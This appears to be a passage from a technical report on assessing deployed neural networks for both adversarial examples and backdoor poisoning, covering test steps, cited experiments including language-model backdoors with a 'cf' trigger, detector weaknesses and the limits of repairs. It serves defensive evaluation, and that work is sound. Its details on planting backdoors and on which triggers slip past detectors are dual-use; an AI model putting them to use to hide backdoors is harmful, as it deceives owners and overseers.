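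The quickest first step may be to reanalyse existing data. Pang and colleagues measured how often PGD and backdoor attacks succeeded on each of their 17 architectures, so anyone with the original figures could calculate the correlation without training any networks. But with only 17 networks, the analysis would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.63, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. Many of the backdoor success rates are near 100%, which would make detection even harder.

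## How to assess a deployed network for both vulnerabilities

The owner of a single network doesn't need to know whether the two vulnerabilities usually go together, because an assessor can measure both directly. A full assessment has six steps:

1. Describe the system and who could tamper with it.
2. Measure adversarial risk with several kinds of perturbation.
3. Measure poisoning susceptibility by retraining copies of the network on poisoned data.
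4. Search the delivered network for triggers.
5. Measure both attacks together.
6. Repeat the measurements after adding any defence.

### Describing the system

The assessor first lists where the training data came from, which existing models the developer reused, and who can alter the inputs, the data or the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a 2025 taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, works well as a checklist. It sorts attackers partly by whether they can query the model and by what they control, such as training data, labels, the model, its inputs or its source code.

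The most important tests depend on who can alter the network's inputs or training data, and how. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, so a network that reads signs needs patch tests more than tests of faint pixel changes. If a hospital trains a network only on its own scans, outsiders may be unable to poison the data, but staff can.

More people may be able to alter the weights than the owner expects. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the security firm Wiz got into customers' private AI files on an SAP platform. Wiz also gained unauthorised access to models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Insiders are a risk too, and Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged a model's training.

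If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the assessor should also obtain the original. According to Reese and colleagues, backdoors are much easier to detect in such models, because a defender can look for anything odd in the difference between the two sets of weights. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

The assessor should also record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The owner can then check that the deployed network is the one the assessor tested.

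### Measuring adversarial risk

The tests should cover L∞, L2, spatial and patch perturbations, each at several budgets. If several attacks are run at the same budget, an image counts as vulnerable when any of them works. Suppose PGD fools a network on 400 of 1,000 images, and a random search fools it on 380, including 50 that PGD missed. Together they fool it on 450 images, so the adversarial risk is at least 45%.

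Results for each class are also worth reporting, because the overall risk can be 20% even when the risk is 80% in a class that makes up 5% of the images. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys evidence that adversarial examples from rare classes tend to be more effective and that poisoned examples in those classes are harder to notice. A dataset with many rare classes could therefore make a network more vulnerable to both attacks without either vulnerability causing the other.

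This step takes fairly little compute. Running 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts on 1,000 images takes 500,000 gradient calculations. Training a CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs takes 5 million, so a dozen such tests take about as much compute as training the network once.

### Measuring poisoning susceptibility

To find out how easily someone could plant a backdoor, the assessor retrains copies of the network on data containing harmless test triggers, such as a small patch and a faint pattern blended into the image, and increases the share of poisoned data from copy to copy. These copies contain working backdoors, so the assessor should keep them away from the deployed system and delete them afterwards.

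An experiment by Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, shows why testing at one poisoning rate isn't enough. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and used the letters "cf" as the trigger. They also tested differentially private training, which protects privacy by shrinking large gradients and adding noise to limit how much any single example can affect the model. The table gives the backdoor's success rate.

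| Poisoned examples (of 67,349) | Ordinary training | Private training, loose setting | Private training, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training would seem to almost eliminate the backdoor if an assessor tested it only with 67 poisoned examples, but to do nothing if the assessor tested it only with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that the training limits each example's influence, but thousands of examples that push the model in the same direction can still have a large combined effect.

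With ordinary training, an attacker needs somewhere between 6 and 67 poisoned examples for a 50% success rate. With the strict setting of private training, the attacker needs about 670, which is at least ten times as many. The strict setting lowered clean accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the loose setting lowered it by up to 2.0.

Each measurement also needs several training runs. In a related experiment with six poisoned examples and no defence, the success rate ranged from 2.1% to 33.9% across five runs.

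For a very large model, retraining even one copy may cost too much. The assessor can instead poison only the last stage of fine-tuning, or train a smaller version from scratch. Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of documents was enough to poison language models of different sizes. A test on a smaller version should therefore use the number of poisoned documents an attacker could supply to the full model, not the same share of the training data.

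### Searching the delivered network for triggers

A network can be hard to poison and still contain a backdoor, so the assessor also has to inspect the delivered weights. Most detectors in the TrojAI programme used one of two methods. Weight analysis, which checks the parameters for statistical oddities, is fast but works best on small models and when the defender has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion, the method behind Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It needs more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially for larger models.

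The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the first four image-classification rounds, the best trigger-inversion results were between 0.91 and 0.93.

Such scores are less reassuring for someone with one network to check. A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can catch 84% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 16% of clean ones, if the suspicion scores it gives to the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. If one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, about 5% of the flagged models will actually have one.

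Less reliable backdoors can also be harder to find. In a round on large language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams built detectors with perfect scores. When the evaluators ran these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst detector did little better than guessing. But in a similar test on question-answering models, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Detectors also tended to work best in the round they were built for. One team's image detectors did well in their own round but poorly in the rounds before and after.

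Adversarial training may cause false alarms in backdoor detectors. Reese and colleagues examined clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored. In one image-classification round, these models differed significantly from other clean models in only one setting: they tended to have a larger adversarial training budget. The pattern didn't appear in every round, and the researchers didn't establish its cause. Still, a defence against adversarial examples could make it harder to check for backdoors. An assessor should calibrate the detector on clean networks that had the same adversarial training, if any are available.

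Once a search finds a pattern that works, the assessor should compare it with a plain patch of the same size in the same place. In tests on traffic-sign classifiers, black and random-noise patches in the background had no effect at any size, while optimised patches there sometimes worked very well. On the sign itself, black patches sometimes worked too, presumably because they hid part of the sign. If a pattern does no better than a black patch, it may only be hiding the object.

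The optimised patches were generally less reliable than the planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost every time. But a real attacker might accept a less reliable trigger, so a modest success rate doesn't show that a pattern arose naturally.

Looking at the reconstructed trigger can help, mainly when the trigger is a patch. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from a list of eight options. For one team's reconstructions, 92% recognised a clownfish patch but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than guessing.

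### Measuring both attacks together

Separate tests can understate the danger, because an attacker who changes both the input and the model can succeed where either change alone would fail. To check for this, the assessor tests a grid of perturbation budgets and poisoning rates, including zero for both. For each combination, the assessor adds the trigger to the test images, searches for a perturbation within the budget, and counts the images that the network assigns to the attacker's target class. The target class and the images should be the same throughout.

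Suppose perturbation alone succeeds on 10% of images and poisoning alone on 15%. If the two successes are independent, the share of images on which at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.15) = 23.5%

If the joint attack succeeds on 80%, the separate tests have badly underestimated what an attacker can do.

With results for each image, the assessor can count the images on which at least one of the separate attacks works, without assuming that the attacks are independent. In this example, that share must be between 15% (if perturbation works only on images where poisoning also works) and 25% (if the two attacks never work on the same image), so at least 55% of the images are vulnerable only to the combination.

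A result of 80% is weaker evidence that the two attacks adapt to each other. If the network assigns 1% of the images to the target class without any attack, and each attack multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is present, the joint attack should succeed on about 66% of them. Only the gap between 66% and 80% then needs further explanation. The 23.5% figure is the better baseline for an owner measuring how much the separate tests missed, and the 66% figure is better for a researcher studying how the attacks interact.

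The assessor should also test the poisoned copies with perturbations but no trigger, because some poisoned data make a model more vulnerable to perturbations in general. The assessor can reuse the copies trained to measure poisoning susceptibility, so the grid requires more attacks but no more training.

### Repeating the tests after each defence

A defence against one attack can make another more effective. Adversarial training, for example, makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Duddu and colleagues suggest that defences have such side effects because they change how much a model overfits or memorises its training data.

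Private training may involve a similar trade-off between the two vulnerabilities. It suppressed the smaller backdoors in the experiment with film reviews, but according to the studies that Duddu and colleagues surveyed, it also tends to leave training examples closer to the decision boundary and to make the loss less smooth. Both changes make adversarial examples easier to find, and retesting only the backdoor would not reveal this.

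After a repair, the assessor should repeat the trigger search and the adversarial tests, rather than only confirming that the old trigger no longer works. *TrojanZoo* (Pang et al.) found that making a model unlearn a known backdoor often introduced new vulnerabilities.

An owner who adds three defences one at a time needs four rounds of testing, one before the first defence and one after each addition. Testing every combination would take eight rounds. The shorter schedule is reasonable unless someone later removes one of the earlier defences, which would create a combination that the assessor never tested.

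### What each level of access allows

Many owners bought or downloaded their network and can't retrain it. Others can only send it inputs and read the answers.

| Step | With the full training pipeline | With the weights only | With queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Yes | From the developer's records | From the developer's records |
| Adversarial risk | Yes | Yes | Only with attacks that don't need gradients |
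| Poisoning susceptibility | Yes | Only for later fine-tuning | No |
| Trigger search | Yes | Yes | Much less thoroughly |
| Both attacks together | Yes | With triggers found in the search or planted by fine-tuning | With known triggers only |
| Repeat after a defence | Yes | For defences added after training | For filters on inputs and outputs |

Measuring poisoning susceptibility takes by far the most computation of any step. With two triggers, two kinds of labelling, three poisoning rates and three seeds, it requires training 36 poisoned networks, plus three clean ones for comparison. This is feasible for a small image classifier. But if the developer uses adversarial training with ten-step PGD, each run takes roughly 11 times as much computation, so training the 39 networks takes as much as training about 430 ordinary ones.

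The joint grid takes less computation. For one trigger with one kind of labelling, it covers nine poisoned networks and three clean ones. Attacking all 12 at four budgets, with the PGD settings described earlier, takes about as much computation as five ordinary training runs. The computation needed to search for triggers depends on the method and usually grows with the number of classes.

An assessor with only query access may need millions of queries to test for adversarial examples. If a random search needs 5,000 queries per image, testing 1,000 images takes 5 million, and the provider may charge for them or block them. If the provider lets customers fine-tune the model, the assessor can also run a limited poisoning test. Otherwise, the assessor has to ask the developer for test results on how easily someone could poison the model.

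### One score or a profile

Pang and colleagues hoped for a single metric covering both attacks, which would have practical uses. Buyers could compare networks easily, regulators could set a minimum, and a developer couldn't advertise good results against one attack while leaving out poor results against the other.

Any average can mislead because it depends on how much weight each attack gets, as the experiments by Weng and colleagues on adversarial training show. The table averages their networks' adversarial risk under PGD with the backdoor's success rate.

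| Dataset | Training | Adversarial risk | Backdoor success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 100% | 64.1% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 51.1% | 99.9% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 99.9% | 3.9% | 51.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 81.6% | 65.4% | 73.5% |

Judged by the average, adversarial training appears to have made the network safer on CIFAR-10 and less safe on ImageNet. Yet on CIFAR-10 the backdoor went from working about two-thirds of the time to almost always. In both cases the network became more resistant to one attack and more vulnerable to the other, and an owner would need to know that before deciding whether to use the defence.

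TrojAI's score for backdoor repairs has a similar problem. The programme called it fidelity and defined it as

fidelity = (fall in attack success ÷ attack success before the repair) × (clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before)

For models that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1. In one competition on image classifiers, a method that removed some of the network's weights had a fidelity of 0.52, and a method that rejected suspicious inputs had 0.79. The backdoors still worked 24% of the time after weight removal and 20% after input rejection, so someone who mainly wanted the backdoor gone would have had little reason to prefer either method. Most of the difference in fidelity came from accuracy on clean inputs. With weight removal, this was 71% in the backdoored models and 51% in the backdoor-free ones. With input rejection, it was 84% and 91%. Fidelity also doesn't measure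 vulnerability to adversarial examples.

A profile that lists each result separately, with the trigger, budget and poisoning rate, avoids these problems but is harder to act on. An owner who needs a yes-or-no decision can set a limit for every measurement and accept the network only if it meets them all. That way, a very good result on one attack can't make up for a dangerous one on another. The owner still has to choose the limits, and should base them on the description of the system. For example, a network trained entirely on data that outsiders can't reach may not need a strict limit on poisoning susceptibility.

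### What existing tools cover

No published tool appears to cover all six steps. The largest collections concentrate on backdoors. The 2020 version of *TrojanZoo* includes 12 attacks and 15 defences. *BackdoorBench* includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. It reports 11,492 tests of an attack against a defence, which is about 22% of the 51,200 possible combinations of its attacks, defences, poisoning rates, architectures and datasets.

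*AMULET* is a software library that can measure both vulnerabilities in the same kind of network. Waheed and colleagues tried it on four versions of the VGG architecture, which they trained on photographs of faces. PGD reduced the networks' accuracy to between 8.6% and 10.1%, and a patch backdoor succeeded between 95.7% and 96.8% of the time. The smallest network was both the most robust and the hardest to backdoor, as expected if the association claim is true. But it led by only about one percentage point on each measure, so this is weak evidence for the claim.

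The library is also meant for studying how a defence against one risk affects others. Its makers have tested backdoors together with private training but not yet with adversarial training, the combination on which earlier studies disagree.

| Resource | What it offers an assessor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *TrojanZoo* | Backdoor attacks, defences and measures of both | Adversarial risk |
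| *BackdoorBench* | Backdoor tests at five poisoning rates | Adversarial risk |
| *AMULET* | Tests for adversarial examples, backdoors, privacy and fairness | Trigger inversion and joint attacks |
| TrojAI | Test models, trigger searches and repair scores | Mostly, checks of the training data |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A shared vocabulary for attackers and attacks | A test procedure |
| Duddu and colleagues | Likely side effects of defences | Measurements for a particular network |

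### Legal requirements and remaining doubts

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both vulnerabilities. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. It doesn't prescribe a test or a maximum success rate, and it doesn't mention attacks that combine poisoned data with altered inputs. A developer could therefore test for each attack separately and never measure the combination. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

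Even a network that passes every test could contain a backdoor. If a trigger fails on all of 1,000 randomly chosen images, the assessor can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than about 0.3% of such images, but this applies only to that trigger. A dishonest developer could have used a different trigger, or a cryptographic backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Reese and colleagues also conclude that no current repair method can guarantee the complete removal of a backdoor.

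The results also go out of date. If the owner fine-tunes the network on new data, its weights no longer match the recorded hash, and the assessor has to measure its adversarial risk again and repeat the search for triggers. The estimate of poisoning susceptibility may still hold if the training procedure and data sources are the same, but someone could have poisoned the new data.
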